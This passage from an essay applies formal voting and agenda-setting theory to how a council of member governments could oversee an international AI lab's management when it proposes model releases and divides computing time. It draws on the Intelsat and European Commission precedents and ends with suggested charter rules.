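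In the nine-member example, management sits five steps above the median, so the argument gives it little support. A lab also has other ways to get the tests done. The charter can bar the council from considering a request without them, and the members can pay an outside group to run them. The argument is stronger for knowledge that nobody can easily require, such as a hunch among the staff that a model behaves oddly in some situation. Management may not follow up the hunch if it expects the council to rewrite its requests.

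#### When amendments don't settle

When proposals differ on a single scale and voters have single-peaked preferences, amendments move a proposal to the median voter's position and stop there. Tsebelis notes that this stability mostly disappears when a vote covers several issues at once. Political scientists proved in the 1960s and 1970s that in such votes, whatever is proposed, some majority will almost always prefer something else.

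Suppose a request also divides 90 units of computing time among three groups, A, B and C, with three members each. An equal split gives each group 30. A and B can join to take 45 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer A 60 and keep 30. B, which now has nothing, can offer C 40 and keep 50. Six of the nine members vote for each change, and the changes can continue indefinitely.

An open rule therefore needs a stopping point, such as a limit of one amendment per member, and the chair needs some power to refuse amendments on other subjects. A chair who decides the order of the votes can influence which version survives, so the founders should set that order too.

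Safety is also a reason to limit amendments. Management may have tested a model only for the release it requested, and an amendment that widened the release would go beyond those tests. A charter could allow amendments that narrow the release or add safeguards, and send any wider version back to management. This rule wouldn't help a council whose management was too cautious. If management requested a 2, the five members who prefer a 4 could only ask it to reconsider.

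### Bundling

Management can recover much of its lost power by adding something popular to the same request. Suppose the charter guarantees access at 3 after a failed vote, and a release needs five votes. The widest request that can pass on its own is a 5. Management then adds a security update for hospitals that already use an older model, and says it will provide the update only if the whole request passes. If every member values the update as much as three steps on the scale, each member's limit rises by three. The member at 4 still casts the deciding vote and now accepts an 8, the same level management could get when the fallback was 0.

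Members gain from the update, but they should have had it anyway. Management also gives up less by bundling than by bargaining for votes one at a time, because a bundle can persuade the whole council at once with something the lab was always going to do.

Requiring each request to cover the terms of one release stops the crudest bundles, but management can still combine popular and unpopular users within a release. A request might give both cancer researchers and advertising companies access, so a member who objected to the advertisers would also have to vote against the researchers.

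Members could have the right to demand separate votes on separate groups of users, but they should not be able to demand one on every part of a proposal. If the council approved hosted access and then rejected the filters on dangerous questions, the lab would have permission for a release that nobody had proposed. A workable test is whether the lab could safely carry out each part without the others. If it couldn't, a member who dislikes one part should have to offer an amendment to the whole proposal.

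Requests that cover many subjects are even more dangerous if management can make a series of them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that an agenda setter who can make a series of proposals gets its favourite outcome if the range of possible policies is rich enough. This holds from any starting point, even though the voters look ahead. Limits on repeat requests partly solve this problem, and narrow requests also help.

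### COMSAT at Intelsat

When the satellite consortium Intelsat began, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) managed its satellite system and held the most powerful vote on its governing committee, where it represented the United States. Congress passed a law in 1962 to set up COMSAT as a private company. Of its fifteen directors, six came from telecommunications carriers, six represented the public, and the president appointed three.

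Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States started with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat, because votes were based on estimated telephone use. New members diluted every founder's share, but the agreement capped the new members' combined share at 17%, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

The partners' protection was a rule that fourteen kinds of important decision needed a set margin of votes beyond the American ones. The partners could refuse a COMSAT proposal if enough of them opposed it, but they could not rewrite it. Any change that needed a majority also needed COMSAT's own votes, so an open rule, which allows amendments, would not have helped them.

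COMSAT had also ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the founding agreements existed, so the other members joined an organisation that had already made one of its main early choices. A lab could begin the same way if a company brought in a nearly finished model.

The committee made most of its decisions unanimously, but we can't tell from that alone whether COMSAT consulted its partners and took their wishes into account, or whether the partners accepted what they could not improve.

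The partners insisted from the start on a later renegotiation, which began in 1969. The final agreements took effect in 1973. They transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat, with a transition that lasted until 1979, and capped the American vote at 40%. The partners evidently thought both powers were worth taking away, though they also had other interests, such as running regional satellite systems.

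According to Forethought, the United States expected to lose its dominant position and accepted this to get a quick agreement. It cared most about early decisions, above all the type of satellite, and it had control when Intelsat made them. Partners in an AI lab should examine a similar offer carefully. If the lab releases open weights in its third year, partners who were promised a share of the drafting in its eighth year won't be able to recall them.

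Forethought's plan for an AI project could recreate part of this arrangement. An American company might win the development contract, draft the deployment requests and share the aims of its government, which would be the dominant voter. The company would also build the systems it proposed to deploy, whereas COMSAT bought its technology from competing outside firms.

If amendments needed a simple majority of the equity, the planned American share of 52% would also let the United States rewrite any request alone, including one that an independent panel had drafted. It would then need other members only for the final vote. Giving each member one vote on amendments avoids this.

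### The European Commission's right of initiative

In most fields, only the European Commission may formally propose an EU law. Governments and the European Parliament can ask it for a proposal, but it may refuse if it gives reasons.

Whether this makes the Commission powerful depends partly on what it wants, because a drafter without strong preferences can control the text for years and change very little. *Is the power of the European Commission underestimated?* contrasts the view that the Commission has no particular policy preferences of its own with the view that it is an "engine of integration" that always wants to go further than the governments do. Formal models of EU politics nearly always assume the second view, but a detailed study by Hartlapp, Metz and Rauh of 48 pieces of policy-making found that the first fitted surprisingly many cases.

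In *Power or Luck?*, Oztas and Kreppel (2022) tested whether the European Commission gets its priorities into law because it has the right to propose or because others already agree with it. They compared its work programmes with the conclusions of national leaders' summits and with reports the Parliament wrote on its own initiative. In *European Commission's Agenda-setting Influence*, a summary for a wider audience, they explain that the Commission succeeds by tailoring its proposals to what the other institutions want.

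*Leading the Band or Just Playing the Tune?*, an earlier paper by the same two scholars, looks at Commission priorities and adopted laws. It distinguishes a technical agenda setter, which writes the proposals, from a political one, which also gets its own priorities adopted. A body with the right to draft but little say in the final decision may have only the technical role.

The evidence from the texts is more mixed. In *One agenda-setter or many?*, Rauh measured how much 2,237 Commission proposals from a 23-year period changed before they became law. Proposals were more likely to pass unchanged when they were less complex, when the Parliament was less involved, and when an experienced department had drafted them and coordinated well with the rest of the Commission. Some departments were better than others at judging what would pass.

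An unchanged text is weak evidence of power, however, because the drafter may have either forced its wishes on everyone or correctly guessed what everyone wanted. The setter model predicts an unchanged text in both cases. Management's proposal of 8 passes without amendment, and so would the proposal of a drafter at 4.

A lab's management could probably do more under a closed rule than the Commission's record suggests. Governments and the Parliament can both amend a Commission proposal, with varying difficulty, and the Commission often needs both to agree. A council that can only accept or reject a proposal has fewer ways to resist. But a lab director who needs the same few governments to approve the next budget has even more reason than the Commission to find out what they want before making a proposal.

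### Sole, shared, rotating and independent drafting

The nine-member example allows a rough comparison of the main options, again with a fallback of 0. The safety board's ideal point is 2.

| Who drafts | Release with five votes needed | Release with six votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 8 | 6 |
| Management, with amendment by simple majority | 4 | 4 |
| Management and the safety board, with rival drafts | 4 to almost 6 | 4 to almost 6 |
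| Management and the safety board, jointly | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Council members in turn | 1 to 8, averaging 4.3 | 1 to 6, averaging 3.9 |
| Safety board alone | 2 | 2 |

Letting only management draft requests is quick and makes it clear who is responsible for a bad one. It makes most sense for routine releases, or where a good fallback or a high threshold already limits what management can get.

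Rival drafts work well if both drafters compete for the council's support. Each moves towards the median to beat the other, and both end up near 4. But a board of experts may think it improper to adjust its draft to win votes, and submit the 2 that it believes is right. Management can then win with a draft just under 6, because the median member finds a 6 and a 2 equally bad. The founders would have to tell the board whether they want its honest opinion or its most competitive draft.

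Joint drafting gives the safety board a veto. With a fallback of 0, the board won't sign a request wider than 4, and how far below 4 the request ends up depends on who bargains better. Either side could also refuse to sign anything, so there are two gatekeepers. That may be acceptable for weight releases, where doing nothing is usually safe, but it would be a bad way to decide on withdrawals.

Governments could share the drafting among themselves instead. CFG warns that member states with much influence over a lab's programme funding might favour projects that helped their own industries. They would face the same temptation when drafting release requests, since a government could write the list of approved users to suit its own companies. Governments would also depend on the staff for technical details. The case for giving governments a role is much stronger for amendments and withdrawals,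 where they respond to something that already exists.

Rotation lets a single drafter secure a permanent release, even though it looks fair and its average outcome in the table is close to the median. With a single vote on each request, every drafter under a simple majority gets exactly what it likes best. The member at 8 therefore needs only one turn to hand out weights, and the cautious members can't take them back when their turns come. Management could also hold a model until it was a friendly government's turn to draft. Cho and Duggan's result suggests that each proposal would move closer to 4 if members were patient and the council could reject a draft and wait for the next drafter.

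An independent board is attractive if its members want roughly what the median government wants. A council that appoints them by majority can look for such people. But experts who will be criticized for a harmful release but not for an unnecessary delay may become more cautious than the governments that chose them. Tsebelis also points out that a group deciding by majority may not have a consistent set of preferences. A board's requests are therefore harder to forecast than those of a director whose views are well known.

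A board's independence also depends on its access to information. If it learns about a model only from staff briefings, it will draft from management's account. CFG wants outside experts to see enough of the lab's activities to advise properly, and the boards it proposes would report directly to the member states. A board that drafts should also have the right to question staff in private and to see test results that management considers unimportant.

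The lab could use different drafters for different models. CFG proposes a Responsible Governance Plan, a set of changes to the lab's own governance that would take effect when AI capabilities reach agreed levels. The lab's Mission Alignment Board could lead the drafting, and the member states would approve the plan. CFG's example is model releases whose stakes grow so large that they need extra oversight. Under a plan like this, management could draft requests for ordinary hosted services, subject to amendment, and an independent board could draft them for models above a set danger level. The founders would have to agree on that level before they know which drafter it will benefit.

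## Limiting repeat requests and step-by-step releases

So far we have assumed that management sends the council one request and accepts the result. In a real lab, management would keep making requests. It could return with a smaller one after a defeat or, after a win, treat the approved release as the starting point for the next. The right to return after a defeat can weaken management, because members hold out for a better offer, while the right to build on each approval can give management nearly everything it wants. A single charter rule, such as a cap on the number of requests per model, may therefore not suit both cases.

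### Returning after a rejection

Suppose management wants a release of width 9, the fallback is 0, and the pivotal member prefers 5 with a probability of 80% and 3 otherwise. A member who prefers 5 would accept anything up to 10, and one who prefers 3 would accept nothing wider than 6. If there is only one vote, management requests 9, which yields an average of 7.2, rather than 6, which is certain to pass.

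Now suppose management can try again if the first request fails, and everyone knows that the director couldn't survive two defeats, so the second request would be the safe 6. A member at 5 prefers a 9 to no release, but votes against it because a 9 is four steps too wide and the 6 that would follow is only one step too wide. The member will accept nothing wider than 6 in the first vote, so management may as well request 6 at once. The right to try again therefore leaves management 1.2 steps worse off on average.

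The economist Ronald Coase described the same problem in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good. He argued, in what is now called the Coase conjecture, that the monopolist can't keep the price high because customers expect it to cut the price later and put off buying.

Holding out works only if the member can believe that management will ask for less after a rejection. Suppose the director can survive a second defeat. If the first rejection revealed nothing, management would still see an 80% chance that the member is at 5 and would risk asking for a 9 again in the last vote. In Evdokimov's two-vote model, applied to this example, the member at 5 approves the first 9 half the time. A rejection then lowers the chance that the member is at 5 to two in three, at which point management is only just willing to repeat the request. The average is still 7.2. More generally, Evdokimov finds that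 when delay does little harm, a setter with two tries does at least as well as a setter with one. Limiting management to a single retry therefore won't restrain it unless it has some other reason to fear losing twice.

A second request can even help management. If the pivotal member's ideal is either 3 or 8, the second request is again 6, but it is now narrower than the keener member wants. A member at 8 would rather accept a 9, which is one step too wide, than wait for a 6, which is two steps too narrow. Management can therefore request a 9 and then a 6, with the same result as if it had offered both at once. A forecaster can judge whether members will hold out by checking whether the second request would be wider or narrower than the keener member's ideal.

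A higher voting threshold makes the comeback request narrower, so keen members may accept a wider release the first time to avoid it. A member at 5 that expects a comeback at 6 accepts nothing wider than 6, but one that expects a comeback at 3 will accept a release as wide as 7. But management also needs more votes, so the net effect could go either way. Evdokimov shows that a higher threshold can sometimes lead to a wider release on average. However, his model often allows several outcomes for the same rule, because the second request can depend on who voted yes to the first.

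New York's school districts may hold a second vote on a revised budget before adopting a contingency plan that bars spending increases. From 2015 to 2019, voters rejected 16.7% to 33.3% of revised budgets each year, so most districts that lost the first vote won the second. These percentages come from few votes, because New York voters rarely reject a first budget. Evdokimov's model predicts that New York's budgets should on average be larger than New Jersey's, where the contingency plan follows the first defeat, but he does not test this.

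#### Returning as often as management likes

In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) study a proposer who can make repeated proposals to a single veto player. They find two very different outcomes when the players lose little by waiting.

In one case, the proposer opens with a demanding request and backs down quickly. If the proposer can't rule out that the veto player wants no change at all, the veto player gets roughly its ideal outcome, unless it wants even more change than the proposer does. For a council whose pivotal member's ideal is 4, the release would be at about 4, the same as under open competition.

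In the other, the proposer starts low. Suppose again that the member may sit at 3 or 5. Management first requests a 1, or very slightly less, and makes clear that if this fails it will ask for a 9 from then on. A member at 3 would never accept a 9, so it takes the 1, which is better than nothing. A member at 5 finds a 1 and a 9 about equally bad and turns the first request down. Management then knows that the member is at 5, so it has no reason to back down and gets its 9. The average is 7.4, compared with 7.2 from a single vote and 6 when members successfully hold out.

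Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call this leapfrogging. It works on a council because a member can reject a request for being too narrow. It can't happen in a shop, where no customer turns down a low price to pay a high one later. They prove that, under certain conditions, a proposer who can leapfrog can do about as well as one who could commit to a plan in advance.

Each side's expectations of the other, rather than the formal rules, determine which of these outcomes occurs. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner describe these expectations as a norm. If management backs down after its first few defeats, the council will probably learn to hold out in later votes.

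Their results also hold for a committee that votes by simple majority, as long as the proposer learns only whether a request passed. They apply less closely to a council of governments, because a lab's management would usually see how each government voted.

### Building on each approval

Suppose three council members share 6 units of computing time equally and the lab's own projects get none. Management proposes a series of new ways to divide the time. Each needs two of the three votes, and each replaces the one before.

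| | Member A | Member B | Member C | Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After the first vote | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| After the second vote | 0 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| After the third vote | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 5.7 |

Two of the three members gain at every vote, so each proposal passes. By the end, management has 5.7 of the 6 units and all three members are far worse off than when they started. Under a unanimity rule, member C would have blocked the first step.

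The members in this example are short-sighted. Member A votes for an extra 0.1 without considering what management will propose next. Ali and colleagues, whose result came up in connection with bundling, show why foresight may not help even experienced diplomats.

The argument runs backwards from the last vote. Assume that members know how many votes remain, and that they vote yes when indifferent.

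| Votes left | What members get if they reject the proposal | What management can get approved | Management's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 6 |

With one vote left, management keeps two members at 2 and takes the third member's share. With two votes left, everyone knows that a rejection leads to that result. The member who would end up with nothing will support any alternative, so management only has to satisfy one of the other two. With three votes left, a rejection leaves two members with nothing, and those two are enough to pass a proposal that gives management everything. Each member votes correctly given what will happen next, and management never has to commit to a plan.

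#### When the trap works

The result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. For every possible outcome except management's favourite, there must be another that both management and a winning coalition strictly prefer, so that management can always find a next step.

Disputes over dividing something scarce nearly always meet this condition, because management can take one member's share and use part of it to please the others. Policy disputes also nearly always meet it if they involve at least three separate issues, such as how widely to release a model, how strict the safeguards should be and how quickly to proceed. With two issues, the condition fails whenever management's ideal lies outside the area that the members' ideals span.

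When all the options lie on a single scale, repeat votes don't help management. Once the nine-member council has approved an 8, a majority opposes anything wider, so management gets an 8 whether it has one vote or ten. Small steps would hurt management. If the council first approves a pilot at 3 that stays in place if a later vote fails, the member at 4 will then accept nothing wider than 5. A council that disagrees only about how widely to release a model can therefore welcome pilots, unless it expects its members to come to rely on the pilot so much that they want a wider release than before.

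In disputes over shares, raising the voting threshold doesn't stop management from getting everything, but it can increase the number of rounds of voting it needs. For a council of nine, three rounds are enough if each proposal needs five or six votes, five if it needs seven, and nine if it needs eight. Only a veto stops the process, and it may protect only the member who holds it. If member A had a veto in the three-member example, it would keep its 2 units, but management could still take B's and C's units. Under Forethought's plan, the protected member would be the United States.

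Making approvals final doesn't help either. Ali and colleagues prove that management gets the same result if the first approved proposal ends the matter and management may return only after rejections. In the second table, management would ask for everything at the first vote, and two members would agree because a rejection would leave them with nothing. This is consistent with the case in which members gain by holding out, because management in that case was unsure what the pivotal member would accept and the dispute ran along one line. Here, management knows the members' preferences and can play them off against one another.

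#### Reconsideration without a deadline

This part of the argument has so far relied on a known last vote. Without one, the members have a defence. *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2008) studies a setter who may reopen a decision for as long as it wants and is likely to get the chance.

In their simplest example, three players divide 6 indivisible dollars by majority vote. The first player is the setter and also votes. They start with 1, 2 and 3 dollars. If there is only one vote, the setter proposes 4, 2 and 0, and the second player accepts because it loses nothing. If the setter can make another proposal afterwards, the second player refuses, because the third player, once left with nothing, would have no reason to oppose a further proposal of 6, 0 and 0. The second player therefore rejects anything that leaves the third with less than 2 dollars, and the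 money ends up split equally. Selfish voters protect each other's shares because the setter can win the vote of a player who has little by offering little.

The protection doesn't always cover everyone. In an example with five players and 10 dollars, the setter's share falls from 7 dollars to 4, but one player still gets nothing.

Diermeier and Fong also find a second set of outcomes in which the setter picks its partners at random and eventually captures almost everything. These outcomes disappear if the legislature must first decide whether to reopen the subject. A short vote on whether to consider a new division of computing time could therefore be more useful to a lab than it looks.

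Ali and colleagues conclude that, when the number of votes matters, a setter does best with several votes and a known deadline, worse with a single vote, and worst with no deadline. A setter without a natural deadline therefore has reason to invent one. A lab's management might say that a supplier's offer of chips expires at the end of the month, or tie the division of computing time to a budget that the council must pass by December.

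All of this is theory, and applying it would be hard because management has to know every member's preferences and plan several votes ahead. But a council of nine governments is small enough that a well-informed director could come fairly close to doing both.

### Rewarding and punishing members across votes

Management can also link votes on unrelated matters by remembering who supported it. *How An Agenda Setter Induces Legislators to Adopt Policies They Oppose* (Dahm and Glazer, 2012) gives an example with 100 legislators and two votes. The agenda setter first proposes to tax each legislator's district $10,000 and keep the $1 million. In the second vote, it will propose the same tax but give $10,001 each to 51 districts. It warns that the districts of legislators who oppose the first proposal will be left out of the 51.

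A legislator who expects the first proposal to pass anyway loses the first $10,000 regardless of their vote. If they vote no, they lose another $10,000 in the second round. If they vote yes, they keep a 51% chance of being included, so their expected loss in the second round is about $4,900. Every legislator is in the same position, so the first proposal can pass unanimously even though it harms all of them.

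In *A Carrot and Stick Approach to Agenda-Setting* (Dahm and Glazer, 2015), the fuller version of the model, the reward can be any scarce resource that the setter controls and the legislators want. In a lab, the obvious one is computing time. Management could imply that governments that voted against a release at 9 will wait longer for their researchers' jobs to run. It would rarely have to punish anyone, because when a member doubts that its vote will change the result, even a small chance of losing its place in the queue is a reason to vote yes.

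That may explain a puzzle about Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the US House of Representatives from 1903 to 1911. Historians describe him as a tyrant who punished disloyal members, but later research on his committee appointments found that he didn't do so consistently. Dahm and Glazer point out that occasional punishment would have been enough.

The threat is much weaker when members know that their votes are decisive. If the three legislators in the 2015 model vote one after another, the setter has to give back at least half of what it would otherwise have taken in the first period. Members who expect to keep meeting indefinitely can also agree to reject such proposals every time, provided they care enough about the future. Governments on a small council could probably manage this better than a hundred legislators, because they talk to each other before votes.

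Dahm and Glazer find that a setter can punish opposition even when ballots are secret. If the first vote isn't unanimous, the setter can favour newly elected legislators over continuing ones in the next round, which punishes everyone who might have voted no. This works because the legislature's membership changes. States rarely join or leave an international lab, so a secret ballot might protect them better, but it would also hide from each country's public how its government had voted.

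The most reliable remedy is to fix each member's share of computing time, as suggested earlier for protecting members who propose withdrawals. The formula has to last, because the setter in the model does better when benefits need approval every year than when they continue automatically. Fixed shares can waste computing time, since a country with few AI researchers may leave its share idle while another country's researchers wait. Letting members trade unused time would recover some of it without returning decisions about allocation to management.

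### Rules to choose from

A **waiting period** after a failed request gives delegates time to study a new proposal and stops management from wearing them down with a vote every week. But it also gives members more reason to accept a proposal now. The member at 5, for example, would reject anything wider than 6 because it expects a 6 next time. If it has to wait a year, and the model will be worth half as much to it by then, it will accept an 8 now. Long waits therefore favour management, particularly for models that become outdated quickly. A few weeks is probably enough for delegates to study a new proposal.

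Whether to set a **limit on the number of requests** depends on what the requests are about. When the lab is dividing computing time or money, a limit of three is among the worst choices because it gives management the known last vote it needs. A limit of one is much safer, and in the three-member example it holds management to 2 units instead of 6. The drawback is that one miscounted vote can block a useful change until the next budget. Having no limit can also work if members learn to protect each other's shares, but then nobody can rely on next year's allocation.

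For release requests on a single scale, it makes more sense to control their direction. The charter could require each new request for the same model to be narrower than the one that failed. Members could then still hold out, but management could not leapfrog, which involves following a narrow request with a wide one. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner show that without leapfrogging a proposer often falls well short of its best result. One drawback is that management will open with inflated requests so that it has room to retreat. Another is that a model may turn out to be safer than anyone thought, so the rule needs an exception for important new evidence, and someone other than management should decide when it applies.

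Instead of approving one stage at a time, the council could **vote once on a whole release plan**. If the three members had seen the final division of 0.1, 0 and 0.2 at the start, all of them would have rejected it. Plans are less attractive when the only question is how widely to release a model. A plan to go from 0 to 8 in three stages gets five votes on the nine-member council, whereas a pilot at 3 followed by a fresh vote leads to 5 at most. The council would also approve the later stages before seeing any evidence from the earlier ones. It could keep the right to stop the plan at each stage, and let management slow the plan down but not change its endpoint.

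**Expiry dates** can win over doubtful members, who may overrate them. Congress set the Bush tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 to expire in 2010, and Senator Dianne Feinstein said that the chance to revisit them had been critical to her support. Congress extended the cuts to 2012 before they expired. Management drafts each renewal proposal and knows years in advance when it will be due. Expiry dates therefore require extra votes and remove some of the protection the council gets from having no deadline. They suit releases, where they force a review of the evidence, much better than they suit shares of computing time, where they would give management a regular opportunity to reward its friends.

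Finally, the council could **compare each proposal with the original baseline** as well as with the current terms. In the three-member example, the first step would still pass because A and B are better off than at the start. The second would fail because only B has more than its original 2 units. This majority test limits management to 2 units. It doesn't protect member C, who loses everything in the first step, and it ties the lab to an arrangement that may become outdated. Resetting the baseline every few years would help keep it current, but members might fight over each reset.

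It may be simplest to let any member propose a return to the baseline, under the same right that lets them propose a withdrawal. In the three-member example, all three would vote to go back at the end, so management, expecting this, would have little reason to start the series of releases. A release of weights can't be undone, so each one needs its own full vote and should never be a later stage of something the council has already approved.

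A charter could combine several of these rules:

> If a request fails, management may submit another for the same model after [21] days. The new request must be narrower than the failed one, unless [the independent safety panel] finds that important new evidence justifies a wider one. The lab shall divide computing time among member states by the formula in [Annex B] for [five] years at a time. Members may trade their shares, but management may not change a member's share or its place in the queue because of how it voted. Between reviews of the formula, the council shall consider a new division only if [a majority of all members] first votes to take up the subject. If the council has changed the terms of a release more than once, any member state may propose returning to the terms that applied before the first change. The proposal passes with the votes of [a majority of all members]. The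 council shall decide on any release of weights in a separate vote, whatever plan it has approved before.

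## Giving the council evidence it can judge

A delegate can see from a request that management wants to offer a hosted service to registered companies, which is a 5 on the release scale. The request may leave out how often the filters fail, or that the lab tested a safer design and dropped it. If the filters are weak enough, a nominal 5 could expose members to as much misuse as an 8. Management knows more than members do about how risky a release is and which other releases were possible, but the forecasts so far have assumed that members can judge what they are voting on.

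A sensible member will therefore ask why management chose this request over the others it could have made. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows that this suspicion is reasonable but can still defeat proposals that would have been good for both sides. The argument is purely theoretical.

### Choosing from eight options

In one model, a proposer privately sees a set of workable options and proposes one. A responder either accepts it or keeps the status quo. An informed responder can see what the proposal is worth to each side, while an uninformed one knows only what options are like in general. The proposer can't tell which kind of responder it faces.

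In the main example, each option is worth *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the responder, and the status quo is worth 0 to both. Options with *x* below 2 are therefore good for both sides, and those with *x* above 2 are good only for the proposer. Ali and colleagues draw *x* for each option at random from a distribution with many small values and a few large ones. The average option is worth 1 to each side, and about 86% of options are good for both. For a lab, *x* could stand for the risk that management leaves in a release to reach more users or to save money on safeguards.

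Suppose there are eight options and a one-in-four chance that the responder is informed. Only two of the eight matter to the proposer: its favourite overall and its favourite among those that are good for both sides. Say the first is worth 4 to the proposer and −2 to the responder, and the second is worth 1.5 to the proposer and 0.5 to the responder.

An informed responder simply rejects the 4 and approves the 1.5. An uninformed responder has no such easy rule.

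- If it always approved, the 4 would pass three times in four and be worth 3 on average to the proposer, which beats a certain 1.5. The proposer would cherry-pick like this so often that the responder would lose by approving.
- If it always refused, a harmful proposal could never pass, so the proposer would offer the option that is good for both. But then the responder would do better to approve.

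The only stable outcome is in between, with the uninformed responder approving about 17% of the time. Cherry-picking then benefits the proposer only when its favourite is worth at least about three times as much to it as the moderate option. If the two are worth 4 and 1.5, the proposer offers the moderate option.

The proposer now offers something good for both sides in about 84% of cases. Informed responders approve all of these that they see, and those approvals make up 21% of all proposals. Uninformed responders approve 17% of the proposals they see, which adds 13 percentage points, so only 34% of all proposals pass.

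Governments don't decide deployment requests at random, so the 17% can also describe management's uncertainty about whether a particular minister will trust management this time. A director could behave well in five out of every six requests and still lose two out of every three votes.

| How the proposal is chosen | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
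| The proposer is bound to offer something good for both if it can | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Someone draws one of the eight options at random | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The proposer would gain about 55% more from a random draw than from choosing for itself, because the responder would have no reason to be suspicious.

### When more options make things worse

With three options or fewer, an uninformed responder approves everything, because the proposer's favourite is rarely extreme. With four or more, an uninformed responder no longer approves everything, and more than half of the possible gains are lost. As the number of options grows, the proposer almost always offers something good for both sides, yet the pass rate falls towards 25%, the share of responders who are informed.

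This happens because a proposer with hundreds of options can nearly always find one just below 2, which gives the responder almost nothing. A cherry-picked option would leave the responder much worse off, so even a small chance of one justifies refusing. The pivotal member in the nine-member example is in the same position. It gains nothing from a release at 8, so any doubt about the safeguards could change its vote from yes to no.

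A more productive proposer can also be worse off. Ali and colleagues give an example, in a version where the proposer searches for options over time, in which doubling the search speed cuts the proposer's average gain by 44% and the responder's by 35%. A lab that used its own AI models to design and test releases could run into this problem.

A good fallback can also make the trap worse. Suppose members care about where a release really falls on the scale after counting its risks, and the pivotal member, at 4, has a one-in-four chance of learning that position.

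- **Fallback of 0.** Management can honestly get an 8 approved and would like a 9. Disguising a 9 as an 8 would gain it only one extra step, which isn't worth the risk of losing everything.
- **Fallback of 3.** Management can honestly get only a 5, two steps above the fallback. A disguised 9 would be six steps above, so cheating is much more tempting.

If management has many designs to choose from, and the typical one would suit the member at 4, the paper's formula implies that nearly every request passes when the fallback is 0. When the fallback is 3, an uninformed member approves only one request in six, and about 38% of requests pass overall. Founders who guarantee some access in order to restrain management therefore need to spend more on evidence.

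### Why management can gain from scrutiny

If the chance of an informed responder rises from one in four to one in two, both sides' average gains double and 68% of proposals pass. In this range, the proposer offers exactly the same proposals despite the added scrutiny. More of them pass, partly because more responders are informed. Uninformed responders can also approve about half the time instead of 17%, because the proposer now runs a bigger risk when it cherry-picks.

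Raising the chance of scrutiny stops benefiting the proposer at about two in three, though the responder continues to gain. At that point uninformed responders already approve everything, so further scrutiny only catches more cherry-picked proposals.

Up to the same point, scrutiny also gives the proposer a reason to search harder for good options, because more of what it finds will pass. The closed rule rewards expertise in a different way. Ali and colleagues distinguish reviewers who help the responder understand a proposal from a rival team that develops alternatives. The rival team could discourage the proposer from looking for good options at all.

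US senators objected to the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 partly because President Wilson had negotiated it without consulting them. They might have been less suspicious of it if he had involved them in designing it. By the same reasoning, a lab's management should probably brief the council's experts while it is still choosing between designs, instead of after it has written the request.

### A menu of releases

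Management could also present several options and let the council choose. Nominating bodies do this for many judicial posts, including seats on the European Court of Human Rights.

An uninformed responder can't tell the options apart, so it either rejects them all or picks one at random. With eight workable options, it can safely pick at random from any menu of three, because even the proposer's three favourites average about 1.9, just below the 2 at which the responder starts to lose.

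Letting the proposer offer two of the same eight options instead of one lowers the pass rate from about a third to about a quarter and leaves the proposer worse off. With a single proposal, the proposer has to choose between satisfying an informed responder and exploiting an uninformed one, but with two it can include a good option for the first purpose and a harmful option for the second. The proposer's two favourites average about 2.2, and an uninformed responder rejects both. The responder is slightly better off than with a single proposal, because it can pick out the good option when it is informed.

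When the number of options is very large, the menu in this example has to contain at least 37% of them to win an uninformed responder's approval. That figure depends on the distribution of options, so it doesn't belong in a charter. But at that rate, a management that had considered 40 designs would have to present about 15, which is more than any council could study.

A lab could instead require the options to be far apart. A menu for one model might look like this:

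| Release scope | Who gets access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government safety testers | The model runs only on the lab's own computers |
| 5 | Registered companies in member states | Identity checks, filters on questions about pathogens, a right to suspend any customer |
| 7 | The public, through a website | The same filters, stricter usage limits, monitoring for misuse |

If the nine members compare options of 1, 5 and 7 in pairs, the 5 beats both of the others. It then passes against a fallback of 0 by seven votes to two. A single request from management would have produced an 8. The gain comes from the spread of the options, so the charter has to specify that spread. Otherwise, management could offer an 8, an 8.5 and a 9.

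Management should also have to test every option on the menu to the same standard. Otherwise it could steer the council by presenting full test results for its favourite and hardly any for the others.

### Nine governments instead of one responder

Ali and colleagues model a single responder, so applying their results to a council is an inference. It seems reasonable when one pivotal member decides the vote and the others' positions are clear. Otherwise, the numbers could change for several reasons.

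Governments might pool their expertise. If three of them each had an independent one-in-four chance of being able to assess a request, there would be a 58% chance that at least one could. If that government told the others what it knew and they believed it, nearly 80% of requests in the eight-option example would pass. But the chances wouldn't be independent if all three relied on the same files from management. A government with private information may also slant what it tells the others, especially if its companies would benefit from the release.

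A council also deals with the same management many times, whereas the responder in the model decides only once. If harmful releases eventually come to light, management has more reason to behave well in order to protect its reputation. This incentive is weakest for a director about to leave and for releases whose harm would take years to show.

### Voting on cues

Members may not need to understand a request in detail if they can rely on simpler signals. Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, adapts Romer and Rosenthal's setter model to voters who know the status quo but can't see exactly what the setter has proposed. Without signals, the setter should propose its own ideal point, because a moderate proposal would win no extra votes if voters can't tell that it is moderate.

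#### What a costly request reveals

One signal is the cost of making a proposal. A setter won't pay for a change worth less than the money, so voters can infer that any proposal is some distance from the status quo. Suppose the fallback is 3 and a request costs management as much as a three-step change is worth to it. A request to widen access must then be for a 6 or more. The five members at 4 and below can vote no without knowing anything else, because they are closer to the fallback than to any such release.

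Lupia tested this in laboratory experiments. The table compares voters with no signal, voters who could see that the setter had paid to make a proposal, and fully informed voters.

| What voters knew | Votes that matched what a fully informed voter would do | Elections won by the option that an informed majority preferred |
|---|---|---|
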